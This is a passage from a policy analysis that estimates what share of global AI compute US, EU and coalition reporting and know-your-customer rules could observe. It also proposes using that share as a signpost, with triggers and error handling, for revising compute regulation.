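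A cluster can also pass through several leases before it reaches a single user. According to a source quoted by Epoch AI in 2025, Oracle was expected to lease the Abilene cluster and sublease it to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. If all three had to report compute under their control, a regulator that added up the reports would count the same chips three times. If only the company "possessing" the cluster had to report, each might argue that one of the others possessed it.

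A regulator could avoid much of this trouble by asking for each building's address, the number of chips in it, its fast connections to other buildings, and the companies that rent the chips. It could then remove duplicates and apply whichever definition it needed. It would still need a threshold for who must report. A low threshold based on a company's total holdings would make it harder for owners to avoid reporting by splitting up a cluster.

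## Putting the parts together into one share with an error range

The share of the world's AI compute that a regulator can observe depends on who owns the chips, where they are, how they are clustered and what the law requires. Multiplying world averages for these factors gives the wrong answer, because large owners tend to have large clusters and are probably also more likely to report them.

Suppose large and small owners each have half of the compute. Large owners keep 80% of theirs in clusters above a reporting threshold and report 95% of that. Small owners keep 20% above the threshold and report half of that. The share of all compute reported is 0.5 × 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20 × 0.50, or 43%. Multiplying the two groups' average rates, 50% above the threshold and 72.5% reported, gives 36%.

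The calculation therefore has to go group by group:

observed share = sum over owner groups of (C × j × a × r) / T

- C is the group's compute, in H100e.
- j is the fraction of C within the regulator's jurisdiction, because of where the chips are or where the owner is incorporated.
- a is the fraction of that compute in clusters above the threshold. For a know-your-customer (KYC) rule, it is the fraction that the owner rents out.
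- r is the fraction of the remaining compute that owners report, and report correctly.
- T is the world's total stock.

Each fraction applies to the compute remaining after the previous step. For instance, if a company's biggest clusters are all in the United States, *a* is higher for a US rule than for the company's compute as a whole. Setting *r* to 1 gives the share a regulator could observe if everyone complied. If no rule is in force, *r* is 0 and so is the product, however large the other factors are.

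### When only the totals are known

Hyperscalers own 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, and 72% of the world total has ended up in the United States, according to its import data. Neither figure shows how much compute is both owned by hyperscalers and in the United States, but together they limit how much it could be.

The overlap can't be larger than the smaller group, so it is at most 71%. For the minimum, 28% of the compute is outside the United States. Even if hyperscalers owned all of that, the other 43% of the world's compute that they own would have to be inside. For any two shares A and B:

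A + B − 100% ≤ overlap ≤ the smaller of A and B

If A and B add up to less than 100%, the minimum is zero. Multiplying 71% by 72% gives 51%, but that would be right only if hyperscalers were no more likely than other owners to put their chips in the United States.

The two figures also cover different periods, with the 71% describing chips sold by the end of 2025 and the 72% describing chips supplied from 2022 to June 2026. The yearly shares that Banyan Hill reproduces imply that the US share was about 68% at the end of 2025, so the overlap at that date is between 39% and 68%. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, puts the US share of "frontier" compute at 75%, which would give an overlap of 46% to 71%.

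Facts about other owners narrow the range. Chinese companies officially bought about 5% of the world's compute, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* considers most of their chips likely to be in China. Smugglers had moved about another 3% there. Hyperscalers own none of that 8%, which is outside the United States, so they can own at most 24 of the 32 percentage points of compute that are abroad. At least 47% of the world's compute is therefore both hyperscaler-owned and in the United States. The maximum falls from 68% to 65% because xAI's 3% is in the United States but doesn't belong to a hyperscaler.

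A range of 47% to 65% is good enough for some purposes, but totals are no longer useful when there is a third condition. If half of the world's compute were in clusters above a threshold, the share that met all three conditions could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. Narrowing that range requires separate estimates for each group of owners.

### Inputs for the end of 2025

The ownership data end in December 2025, so all four cases below use that date.

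| Owner group | H100e | Share of stock |
|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | 14.2 million | 71% |
| CoreWeave and xAI | 1.4 million | 7% |
| Chinese companies, official purchases | 1.0 million | 5% |
| Chips smuggled to China | 0.7 million | 3% |
| Everyone else | 2.7 million | 14% |
| *World* | *20.0 million* | *100%* |

"Counting the world's AI chips" explains the total, and "Who owns the chips and who uses them" explains how it is divided among owners. The figure for smuggled chips is Epoch AI's median estimate from "Where the chips are, and the chips official records miss", which this section subtracts from the "Other" category. The scope of each rule is as described in "What reporting and customer-identification rules let regulators see".

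There is less evidence on cluster size for this date than for late 2026, the period that "How much compute sits in clusters above a reporting threshold" covers. Epoch AI's data-center hub started with 13 large American sites that held about 2.5 million H100e, or roughly 15% of the chips delivered by then, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By the end of March 2026, the hub's sites had 5.2 million H100e in operation, or 26% of everything sold through 2025, according to *Largest AI Data Center*.

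Epoch AI reports that the hub's coverage had risen to 44% across 86 sites by September 2026. Much of that increase probably came from finding more sites, so the 26% for the end-2025 stock is likely well below the true share in large data centers. The size of that gap is a guess, and the cases depend heavily on it.

### A US cluster-reporting rule

If the United States had adopted the 2024 proposal, with its threshold of 10^20 operations per second, the rule would have covered American companies' foreign branches but might have missed their foreign subsidiaries.

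| Input | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers, within jurisdiction | 66% | 90% | 100% | low value calculated, others assumed |
| Hyperscalers, above threshold | 35% | 50% | 80% | assumed |
| CoreWeave and xAI, within jurisdiction | 100% | 100% | 100% | assumed, as both are American companies |
| CoreWeave and xAI, above threshold | 40% | 60% | 90% | low value is roughly xAI alone, others assumed |
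| Everyone else, within jurisdiction | 35% | 35% | 50% | assumed |
| Everyone else, above threshold | 0% | 10% | 40% | assumed |
| Reported correctly, all owners | 80% | 90% | 100% | assumed |

The 66% comes from the overlap bounds. If hyperscalers own 71% of the world's compute, including at least 47 percentage points in the United States, then at least 66% of their compute is there (47/71). The central value assumes that 80% is there and that half of the rest is in foreign branches. Because the proposal doesn't specify the numerical precision, the low values for cluster size assume a threshold of 101,000 H100s and the high values assume 50,500.

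The central case works out as follows, in millions of H100e:

- hyperscalers: 14.2 × 0.90 × 0.50 = 6.39
- CoreWeave and xAI: 1.4 × 1.00 × 0.60 = 0.84
- everyone else: 2.7 × 0.35 × 0.10 = 0.09

These add up to 7.3 million. If owners correctly report 90% of it, the government learns of about 6.6 million H100e, or 33% of the world's stock. The low inputs give a share of 15%, and the high inputs give 66%.

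The 33% figure is low almost entirely because of the threshold, since American companies own most of the world's compute and most of it is in the United States. With a threshold of 1,000 H100e, the central estimate would be 60%, assuming that clusters above the threshold held 90% of the hyperscalers' compute, 95% of CoreWeave's and xAI's, and 60% of everyone else's.

### A US rule on cloud customers

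A KYC rule can cover a small cluster as easily as a large one, but it doesn't cover compute that a company keeps for its own use. The rule considered here would require American cloud providers to identify every customer, foreign or American, wherever the chips are, which is broader than the 2024 proposal.

The main input is how much compute hyperscalers rent out. Oracle rents out nearly all of its 1 million H100e, Meta rents out none, and Google rents out half of its 5 million, less what runs Google's own models. Microsoft and Amazon own 6 million between them, and how much of that they keep for themselves is a guess.

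| Input | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Amazon, rented out | 50% | 75% | 100% | assumed |
| Google Cloud, used for Google's own models | 60% | 35% | 20% | Epoch AI's guess and range |
| Hyperscalers, rented out | 5.0 million | 7.1 million | 9.0 million | calculated |
| CoreWeave, rented out | 0.85 million | 0.85 million | 0.85 million | assumed to be its whole stock |
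| Other American clouds, rented out | 0.3 million | 0.6 million | 1.1 million | assumed |
| Customers correctly identified | 70% | 85% | 100% | assumed |

In the central case, 8.55 million H100e × 85% is 7.3 million, or 36% of the world's stock. The range is 22% to 55%.

A customer counts as identified in these figures only if the regulator can trace the chips to the company that finally uses them. For most of CoreWeave's business, the regulator would probably have to combine CoreWeave's records with Microsoft's to do this.

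Limiting the rule to foreign customers, as the 2024 proposal did, would greatly reduce the share. OpenAI and Anthropic, both American, were using about 2.9 million H100e at the end of 2025, most of it rented. If a fifth of the 8.55 million H100e that American clouds own and rent out weren't running yet, about 6.8 million were in operation, and these two companies would account for around 43% of that. A rule on foreign customers could then cover at most 21% of the world's stock. No published figure shows how much foreign customers rent, but if it were a quarter of all rentals, the rule would reveal the users of about 9% of the world's compute.

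### The EU alone, and a coalition with China

The European Union has much less AI compute to observe. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project, puts Europe's share of AI compute at 5%, and MUFG puts the EU's at under 5%. Pilz and colleagues found that Germany and other countries once prominent in supercomputing play only marginal roles in AI supercomputers.

The EU's share could still be higher than these figures. In MUFG's chart, countries other than the United States, China and the EU members hold only about 5% in total, whereas in the customs estimates all countries outside the United States and China, including the EU members, hold about 20%. The gap may only mean that frontier clusters are more concentrated than AI chips in general. The values used here are 3%, 5% and 8%, of which the 3% and 8% are assumptions.

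If the EU required reports from every site on its territory above 10^20 operations per second, it would observe about 1% of the world's AI compute, with a range of 0% to 4%. This assumes the same compliance as in the US case and that 20% of European compute is above the threshold, with a range of 0% to 50%. Lowering the threshold to 1,000 H100e would raise the central estimate to 3%, assuming 75% of European compute is above it.

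The EU could try to get around this by requiring any company that does business in Europe to report its clusters worldwide. If all five hyperscalers complied fully, their reports would cover about 7 million H100e even at the 10^20 threshold, more than a third of the world's stock. However, European officials might not be able to check or enforce reports about a data center in Texas.

For the coalition, suppose the United States, the EU and China all adopt the 10^20 threshold, apply it both to sites on their territory and to companies based there (including foreign subsidiaries), and share the reports. The additional inputs are all assumptions:

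| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies, above threshold | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Smuggled chips, above threshold | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Everyone else, within jurisdiction | 60% | 60% | 90% |

The central result is 37%, only four percentage points above the figure for the US rule alone. Three of those points come from closing the gap for American companies' foreign subsidiaries, and China adds less than one. Chinese companies own little of the world's compute, and researchers have found few Chinese sites that would exceed the threshold.

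China matters more with a lower threshold. At 1,000 H100e, if 80% of Chinese companies' official compute and half of the smuggled compute were above the threshold, the coalition would observe 73%. About five points of that would come from chips in China, including smuggled ones. The owners of smuggled chips probably wouldn't admit to having them, since a report shared with Washington would help American investigators trace their suppliers.

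| Rule | Low | Central | High | Central, with a threshold of 1,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cluster reporting at 10^20 | 15% | 33% | 66% | 60% |
| US cloud KYC, all customers | 22% | 36% | 55% | no threshold |
| EU cluster reporting at 10^20 | 0% | 1% | 4% | 3% |
| Coalition of the US, EU and China at 10^20 | 22% | 37% | 72% | 73% |

Adding the first two rows would count many chips twice. Much of the compute in large clusters is also rented, so a government with both rules would often learn about the same chips from each.

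### What governments receive today

None of these four rules is in force, so the share reported under them today is zero. Officials have some related information, such as BIS's shipment reports and the EU's energy reports, but it does not provide a public figure for the share of world compute.

Outside researchers cover a larger share of compute than any mandatory reporting system. An official who read Epoch AI's hub in November 2026 would find estimates for sites that Epoch AI says hold about 45% of the world's operating compute. That share is above the central estimate for the US cluster rule, though it is for a later date, and the site estimates often omit who is using the chips. A legally required report could include that information, and there would be penalties for false answers.

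### How errors carry through

Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's sales data span a factor of about two, but the hyperscalers' 71% share is less uncertain than that because an error that affects every owner equally does not change their shares. If every chipmaker had sold 25% more chips than Epoch estimates, and every owner had 25% more, the total would be 25 million H100e and the hyperscalers would still own 71%.

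Most real errors cancel only partly. Let S be a group's share, h the relative error in the group's compute, and o the relative error in everyone else's. For small errors:

change in share ≈ S × (1 − S) × (h − o)

At 71%, S × (1 − S) is about 0.21, so if the estimate for hyperscalers is 10% too high and the estimate for everyone else is right, the share is about two points too high. If both estimates are 10% too high, the errors cancel and the share is correct.

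An error in Nvidia's prices has an intermediate effect on the share. Nvidia had sold about 13 million of the 20 million H100e, and hyperscalers had bought around 60% of those. If Nvidia had sold 10% more chips than estimated, the world total would rise by 6.5%, but the hyperscalers' share would fall by less than one point, to 70.3%. Assigning chips to the wrong owner changes the share more. Moving a million H100e from hyperscalers to neoclouds lowers the hyperscalers' share by five points and leaves the total unchanged.

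Delays in installing chips, which Epoch AI estimates left 4 to 8 million H100e idle at the end of 2025, work the same way. If every owner had the same delay, each owner's share of running chips would equal its share of chips sold. If hyperscalers were running 75% of their chips and everyone else 90%, the hyperscalers' share of operating compute would be 67%.

Correlated errors can also make a comparison more certain than it looks. Epoch AI warns that two companies' intervals may overlap even when it is fairly clear which company has more Nvidia compute, because both intervals include the same uncertainty about Nvidia's total sales. Holding that total fixed may remove the overlap.

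If researchers add up estimates that share an error but treat the errors as independent, the error range for the total will be too narrow. Suppose a stock of chips consists of 12 quarters of equal sales, and each quarter's estimate could be off by 20%. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total could be off by about 20% / √12, or 6%. If they all come from one wrong price, the total could be off by the full 20%.

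In its smuggling estimate, Epoch AI divided 2025 into three parts and drew the volume for each separately. That made the year's total look more certain than it should have, so Epoch multiplied all three volumes by a shared random factor, usually between about 0.4 and 2.3. A careful simulation of the observed share would need similar shared factors for chip prices, for the delay between sale and installation, and for any legal interpretation that affects many owners at once.

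The factors in the formula also constrain each other. If only 66% of the hyperscalers' compute were in the United States, nearly everything that CoreWeave, xAI and the legal part of "everyone else" own would have to be there too for the US total to reach 68%. A simulation that drew these fractions independently would produce combinations that contradict the import data.

The low and high values in the tables set nearly every uncertain input to its unfavorable or favorable end at once, which is unlikely to happen by chance, so they are not 90% intervals. For the hyperscalers under the US cluster rule, the all-high result is 4.3 times the all-low one. If the ranges for jurisdiction, cluster size and reporting were independent 90% intervals, the combined 90% interval would span a factor of about 2.6, or roughly 20% to 53% around the central estimate of 33%. This range is still wide, and its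 inputs are mostly assumptions.

About three-quarters of the spread in that calculation comes from one input, the fraction of compute above the threshold. Better data on Nvidia's prices would barely improve the US estimate, while a reliable list of the hyperscalers' clusters would improve it a lot.

The KYC estimate depends most on how much compute Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out, which each company knows but doesn't publish. The EU estimate depends most on the number of very large sites in Europe, since one site with 100,000 H100e would add half a percentage point. For the coalition, cluster size again matters most. Even if China's reports were entirely false, the central estimate at the 10^20 threshold would fall by only one percentage point.

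An error in the estimate of China's stock would change the US rule's share more than the coalition's. If China had twice as much compute as estimated, the world total would be 21.7 million H100e. With the 1,000 H100e threshold, the US rule's share would then fall from 60% to 56%, because the additional chips would count in the total but not in the reports. The coalition's share would fall from 73% to 72%.

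Legal and practical reach can also be the largest uncertainty. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* models how much the US rule of November 2026 will delay China's access to compute and finds that the rule's effective reach explains about half the spread in the results. That reach depends on what the rule covers, how many licenses BIS approves and how much compute leaks through intermediaries.

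### How much compute is left over

Someone could object that the share is the wrong thing to measure. A dangerous training run needs a certain amount of compute, and even a small unobserved share of a very large stock may be enough for one.

Take Grok 4, a model by xAI. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training it took about 5 × 10^26 operations. If an H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, which is about 40% of its 16-bit peak, the run needs:

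5 × 10^26 / 4 × 10^14 = 1.25 × 10^12 seconds on one H100

About 145,000 H100s could finish the run in a hundred days, or 8.64 million seconds. If a regulator could see everything the hyperscalers own and nothing else, it would miss 29% of the world's 20 million H100e. That is 5.8 million H100e, enough for 40 such runs at once. The regulator would have to observe more than 99.3% of the world's compute to leave too little for even one such run.

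Growth in the stock makes this worse. If the stock reaches 52 million H100e a year later and the observed share stays at 71%, the unobserved stock grows from 5.8 million to 15 million. Keeping it at 5.8 million would require an observed share of 89%. At the rate of sales growth that Epoch AI finds, the unobserved stock could grow rapidly even if the observed share rose slowly.

Whether that blind spot is becoming more dangerous depends on which models the regulator is worried about. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used for the largest training runs grows by a factor of 4 to 5 each year, though with limited data after early 2025. At 4.5 times a year, the 15 million H100e would cover only about 23 runs at the new frontier, down from 40. But if a model of Grok 4's size is already dangerous, the number of possible runs at that size has risen to about 104.

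The usual reply is that the remaining compute is scattered among many owners and mostly does ordinary work. The 5.8 million H100e are enough chips for forty runs, but they are not grouped into forty clusters. They include chips in universities, carmakers and small clouds in many countries, and nobody could easily combine them for one job.

Some evidence suggests that ownership is scattered. If CoreWeave has more compute than the next 15 American and European neoclouds combined, those 15 companies average less than 57,000 H100e each, so most of them couldn't complete the Grok 4 run in 100 days with everything they own. Most of the sites known to be large enough are also widely known. According to Epoch AI, the largest data center in September 2024 had about 100,000 H100e, and Colossus 1 had twice that by February 2025. At least nine sites had more than 145,000 by late 2026, all of them in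 the United States and associated with familiar companies.

Chips that hyperscalers don't own are not necessarily scattered, though, as Grok 4 shows. Its developer, xAI, is not a hyperscaler, so its chips are part of the 29%, but regulators enforcing a US rule could easily find the company. CoreWeave, xAI and Chinese companies together own 2.4 million of the 5.8 million H100e, and none of them is small or obscure.

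The strongest evidence against the reply comes from Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk estimates that in November 2026 Chinese AI companies were renting about 1.2 million H100e abroad in clusters large enough for advanced training (more than 2,000 chips). It now thinks rentals supply about a fifth of China's compute, down from its earlier estimate of more than a third. By its count of Epoch's data, three data centers in Johor, Malaysia, hold roughly 94% of the tracked overseas compute at sites linked to Chinese tenants, so this compute is concentrated rather than scattered. ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative, and the link to Chinese tenants is partly inferred.

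It is less clear whether that compute does ordinary work. DayOne runs two of the three Johor sites, and 69% of its revenue comes from a customer that ChinaTalk thinks is ByteDance, so some of those chips may only recommend videos. But ChinaTalk also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that six leading models from four Chinese labs show signs of having used Blackwell chips, which the labs could have obtained only by renting or smuggling them. Chips used to recommend videos this month could also be used to train a model next month.

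For the rest of the world, the claim that most compute is used for ordinary work is inferred by elimination from Epoch AI's estimate that the five largest developers used less than half of the operating compute. Epoch doesn't break down the remainder. Its likely uses include smaller developers' models and models for biology, which may be what a regulator is looking for.

Smuggled chips could be scattered or concentrated. Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 H100e would be enough for four or five runs the size of Grok 4. Many sellers handled small lots, which suggests small clusters, but a buyer who took most of the chips in either the Supermicro or the Megaspeed case could have a cluster of around 100,000 H100e.

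A developer who can wait longer also needs fewer chips. With 101,000 H100s, the same run takes 143 days, and with 50,500 it takes 287. A cluster just under the 10^20 threshold, on either reading, could therefore train a model the size of Grok 4 in five to ten months. Under the central estimate for the US cluster rule, 13.4 million H100e go unreported, and about 8.5 million of those belong to hyperscalers. The government would know who owns most of the unreported compute, but would need another rule, such as KYC, to find out whether anyone was using it for a long training run.

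## Using the share as a signpost for policy

An estimate of the observed share at one date shows whether compute-based rules could work now. If analysts repeated the estimate every quarter using the same method, a government could also see its rules losing reach while there was still time to change them. Planners call an indicator used this way a signpost.

The term "signpost" comes from assumption-based planning, a method that researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, developed for the US Army around 1990. The Army wanted to plan its doctrine up to 30 years ahead, and extrapolating trends worked badly over such a long period. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) instead start from an existing plan and look for the assumptions behind it. An assumption is important if the plan would have to change significantly once it proved false. In a later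 book with the same title, Dewar calls such assumptions "load-bearing".

For each load-bearing assumption that could plausibly fail, planners define signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions. A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly indicates a change in how vulnerable the assumption is. A shaping action is usually meant to keep the assumption true, and a hedging action prepares for its failure. If the plan is to drive to a restaurant in an unreliable car, Dewar would count repairing the car as shaping and arranging to borrow a neighbor's as hedging.

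Dewar and colleagues recount how the oil company Shell used signposts when it considered building an expensive platform for North Atlantic gas. The platform depended on high gas prices, which could collapse if European countries dropped their informal limit on Soviet gas. Shell therefore watched for signs of political change in the Soviet Union, including the rise of possible reformers such as Mikhail Gorbachev. As a hedge, it worked to make the platform cheaper.

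Cluster reporting and know-your-customer (KYC) rules rely on the assumption that regulators can observe most AI compute, because both depend on a manageable number of known companies. Extending the rules to neoclouds before they grow would be a shaping action, which helps keep the assumption true. Drafting a rule requiring chip sellers to report similar information, and keeping it ready, would be a hedge in case the assumption fails.

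### From a signpost to a tipping point

A signpost has to be unambiguous, which is difficult to achieve. In one of RAND's examples, the Army's plans assumed that the United States would remain the world's policeman. If the United Nations stepped into a conflict instead, that would be some evidence against the assumption, but even several such cases wouldn't be conclusive. Similarly, a large chip order from an unfamiliar neocloud suggests that ownership is spreading, but Microsoft could place a larger order the next month.

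A numerical share helps with this if the government decides in advance which values matter. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, drew on assumption-based planning to design a water management plan for the Rhine delta. They define an adaptation tipping point as the conditions under which an action no longer meets its objectives. A dike might reach its tipping point at a certain sea level, whether the sea gets there in 40 years or 60. They also use triggers, the signpost values at which the government starts an action it has already prepared.

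If the objective is to observe most AI compute, the natural tipping point is 50%. A government that wanted to leave too little unobserved compute for even one large training run would need a tipping point above 99%, and the observable share is already well below that.

### Specifying the indicator

Two analysts with the same data could easily calculate different shares, and the specification below would prevent most of these differences. It describes a simple indicator based on the 71% of AI compute that hyperscalers own. The indicator assumes a duty that doesn't exist, so it measures what BIS could learn rather than what it knows.

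| Choice | Specification | Effect of a different choice |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | BIS | the EU alone would observe a few percent at most in the central estimates |
| Fact | which company controls the chips | far fewer chips have a known end user |
| Channel | reports from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle on all their AI chips worldwide, with full compliance | adding CoreWeave would add four points |
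| Unit | H100e | an index of inference capacity would give newer chips more weight |
| Threshold | none | at 10^20 operations per second, the central estimate for a US rule is 33% |
| Date | chips delivered by the last day of a calendar quarter | counting only running chips could lower the share by several points |
| Smuggled chips | part of the world total, and unobserved | leaving them out would raise the share to about 73% |
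| Rented compute | counts once, under the cloud company that owns it | a KYC version would count only rented chips with an identified user |
| Revisions | analysts recalculate all past quarters and keep the old versions | comparing different versions would mix new methods with real changes |

The specification names the companies because the five largest owners could change. If SpaceX overtook Oracle, an indicator that tracked "the five largest owners" would start to measure a different group, as Nvidia's percentages did when Nvidia changed which customers they covered.

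The definition of control should also cover joint ventures, such as the one that Epoch AI expects to own Meta's planned Hyperion data center. One workable rule is to assign chips to the company that has the right to decide who uses them. Chips that a company has pledged as loan collateral would then still count as its own.

A KYC version of the indicator would be harder to calculate. Epoch AI's estimates of use cover only five large developers, so most smaller customers would be missing.

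### How fast the share can move

The observed share changes quickly because the stock of chips grows quickly. Let V be today's observed share, g the factor by which the stock grows in a year, and f the observed share of the chips added during that year. For every 1 H100e in today's stock, regulators can observe V. A year later the stock is g, of which g − 1 is new, and regulators can observe a fraction f of the new part. So:

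next year's share = (V + (g − 1) × f) / g

Take V = 71%, g = 2.6 and f = 53%:

(0.71 + 1.6 × 0.53) / 2.6 = 0.60

The share falls from 71% to about 60% in one year, even though regulators can still observe every chip they could observe before. This is an illustration, not a forecast. The 53% is roughly the share of Nvidia's chips that hyperscalers would get if they provided half of its data-center revenue and paid 10% less per chip than other customers.

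The true f is probably higher, because hyperscalers also get most of the chips that Google and Amazon design. The world added about 13 million H100e in 2025, and the hyperscalers' share of the stock rose to 71%, so they must have received roughly 71% to 75% of the new compute. If Nvidia supplies 65% of new compute in 2026, and hyperscalers buy 55% of that and 80% of the rest, f is about 64%. The 80% is a guess that allows for Anthropic's purchases of TPUs.

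The table starts from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which 5.8 million were unobserved, and applies a growth factor of 2.6 to every case.

| Observed share of new chips | Observed share after a year | Unobserved compute after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 53% (the illustration) | 60% | 20.8 million H100e |
| 64% (rough guess for 2026) | 67% | 17.3 million H100e |
| 71% (same as the existing stock) | 71% | 15.1 million H100e |
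| 75% (top of the range for 2025) | 73% | 13.8 million H100e |

The growth rate matters much less than f. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. Using g = 3 in the illustration gives 59% instead of 60%, but raising f by ten percentage points raises next year's share by about six points.

If f and g stay the same for n years, the formula becomes:

share after n years = f + (V − f) / g^n

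The gap between the share and f shrinks by a factor of 2.6 every year. With f at 53%, the share would be 60% after one year, 56% after two and 54% after three, and it would never fall below 53%. Whether regulators can still observe most AI compute in a few years therefore depends almost entirely on who buys the new chips.

The equation leaves out changes to chips that are already installed. When SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, 280,000 H100e switched from in-house to rented use, which would have changed a KYC version of the indicator even though no chips were sold. A cluster can cross a reporting threshold as it grows, which makes its older chips reportable too. A court or a new president can also change the share suddenly.

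### Three figures instead of one

In the last row of the table, the observed share rises by two points while unobserved compute more than doubles. Whether an official thought things were improving would depend on which figure they saw. It would be better to publish three figures together: the observed share, the absolute amount of unobserved compute, and the observed share of chips added over the past year.

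The share of new chips gives the earliest warning. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, distinguish signposts that track outside causes, such as sea level, from those that track how well a policy is performing, such as flood damage. Tracking a cause usually gives an earlier and clearer signal, but officials may find damage more convincing because it is what they are trying to prevent. For AI compute, the cause to track is who buys new chips, while the observed share of the whole stock measures the policy's performance.

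### Warning time and the time to change a rule

A warning is useful only if it arrives early enough to act on. Haasnoot and colleagues subtract the lead time, which is how long the next action takes to study, prepare and carry out, from the date of the tipping point. This gives the last date on which a government can start and still finish before the tipping point.

Rules on compute can take a long time to put in place. The cloud KYC rules still weren't final four years after the order that called for them, and BIS took most of a year just to propose a cluster-reporting rule. Eighteen months from decision to working rule would be fairly quick.

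Publication adds to the delay. Epoch AI ended its analysis of the hyperscalers' share with the fourth quarter of 2025 because the next quarter's data weren't final. If figures appear six months after the date they describe, they leave out nearly 40% of the compute that exists on publication day, because the stock has grown by a factor of about 1.6.

These two delays add up to two years. Suppose that only 40% of new chips are observable from now on. Even if regulators could observe every existing chip today, the share in two years would be:

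0.40 + (1.00 − 0.40) / 2.6² = 0.49

In this case, no trigger based on the observed share of the existing stock, however high, would give two years' warning before that share fell below 50%. The trigger for starting work on a new rule should instead use the observed share of new chips. If that share stays below 50%, the observed share of the total stock will eventually fall below 50% too, whatever its level today.

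The levels below are a reasonable place to start, though choosing them is partly a matter of judgment.

| Indicator | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Observed share of new chips, past four quarters | below 60% | survey neoclouds and other owners, and draft a broader rule |
| Observed share of new chips, past four quarters | below 50% | propose the broader rule |
| Observed share of the whole stock | below 55% | reconsider whether rules on large owners are still the right approach |
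| Unobserved compute | twice its level at the last review | review thresholds and enforcement staff |

With f at 53%, the first trigger would apply within the first year, once the figures were published, and the third about two and a half years after the start. The last trigger would apply often. If the observed share stayed constant, unobserved compute would double about every nine months.

Some actions shouldn't wait for a trigger. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to consider acting now if warning would come too late to complete the action, or if there would be no warning and the organization couldn't act quickly enough after the assumption fails. A survey of chip owners can wait, since BIS has run one before. A law from Congress that clearly covers cloud access could take longer to pass than the warning time any of these indicators would give, so a government that wants one as a hedge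 should start early.

### False alarms and missed alarms

A trigger also has to allow for errors in the estimate. Suppose the estimated share has a standard error of three points, about the size of the change in the hyperscalers' share when Epoch AI corrected its double count of Oracle's chips. If the trigger is 55% and the true share is 58%, the estimate has about a 16% chance of falling below the trigger and causing a false alarm. If the true share has already fallen to 50%, the estimate has about a 5% chance of still being above 55%. A trigger of 50% would cause fewer false alarms, but it would miss half of the cases where the true share is at the tipping point.

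Waiting for a second low reading is a weaker safeguard here than usual. If a wrong chip price makes the estimate too low this quarter, it will probably do the same next quarter, so waiting would mainly delay a response by three months.

The share of new chips is more sensitive to error if analysts calculate it by subtracting one stock estimate from the next. If the estimated share of the stock is one point too high at the start of a year and one point too low at the end, the calculated share of new chips is about two points too low. Over a single quarter, when the stock grows by only 27%, the same two errors make the calculated share more than eight points too low. Analysts should therefore estimate purchases directly, as Epoch AI does with quarterly sales, and add up four quarters before comparing the result with a trigger.

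False alarms matter less if the first response takes little effort. When the Dutch government's Delta Programme, which manages the country's flood defenses and fresh water, saw signs that the sea might rise faster than its scenarios assumed, it commissioned more research before changing its plan, according to Haasnoot and colleagues. The survey in the table of triggers is likewise meant to gather information before any change of plan. If it showed that most of the new buyers were well-known American companies, BIS could extend its reporting duty to them by name without rethinking its approach.

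### When the method changes

Revisions to the data can look like real changes in the observed share. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for chip sales lists a new TPU model on 29 January and the large cut to Amazon's Trainium2 on 23 March. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for chip owners lists the Oracle correction on 15 April and the addition of smuggled Nvidia chips on 30 April. All four revisions, made in about three months, are relevant to some version of the observed share.

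The Trainium2 cut lowers the hyperscalers' share at the end of 2025 by about one point, and the Oracle correction raises it by about three. Their share rose by eight points over seven quarters, so a three-point revision equals about eight months of real change.

The whole series should be recalculated whenever the method changes, and trends should be judged only within one version. Publishing estimates from both the old and new methods for a year would let officials see how much of a change came from the method. A revision alone shouldn't set off a trigger based on a trend. But if better data showed that the share had been 48% all along instead of 52%, the government would still have a problem, and it shouldn't ignore that just because the share hadn't changed recently.

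### Who should publish the figures

Epoch AI is the obvious candidate because it already estimates sales, owners, users, imports and individual sites. Someone would still have to combine these datasets, which cover different dates. Epoch AI updated its sales and import data in November 2026, while its ownership figures end in December 2025. It also relies heavily on the research that industry analysts make public, and warns against treating its estimates as a substitute for the research they sell, which a government could buy.

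Depending on a single research organization is risky, since its funders or staff may lose interest. Pilz and colleagues intended their dataset of AI supercomputers to help policymakers track ownership and national competitiveness, but within two years it was too old for a current estimate. A government that attached legal consequences to a number would need to ensure that someone kept producing it.

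BIS has the best access to confidential data, but it would be evaluating its own rules. The Delta Programme offers a useful model. It appointed a "Signal Group" of ten experts from research institutes to follow outside developments and warn when the plan needed action or adjustment, while a separate group checks whether existing measures are working. Haasnoot and colleagues report that some people involved doubted the need for this, because the programme already reviewed its plans every six years. That objection would be much weaker for AI compute, because the stock would double eight times in six years if its present growth rate could last that long.

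A similar panel for AI compute could publish its own estimate with an error range, while BIS decided how to respond. With legal access to confidential records, it could improve on the public estimates in several ways:

- Nvidia's own estimates of what its indirect customers buy would help to break down the "Other" category, which is where a loss of visibility is most likely to begin.
- Customs declarations that name the importer would show who received chips abroad, though smugglers would still lie on them.
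- Hyperscalers could say what fraction of their compute they rent out, which is the largest unknown in the KYC estimate.
- A survey of cluster sizes would reduce the largest source of uncertainty in the estimate for a US cluster-reporting rule.

Companies would object to publishing most of this data, and answers to BIS surveys are confidential by law. The panel could publish just one total for all owners, rounded to the nearest five percentage points. That would be precise enough for a yearly check against the triggers and reveal little about any one company.

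### Staying below the threshold

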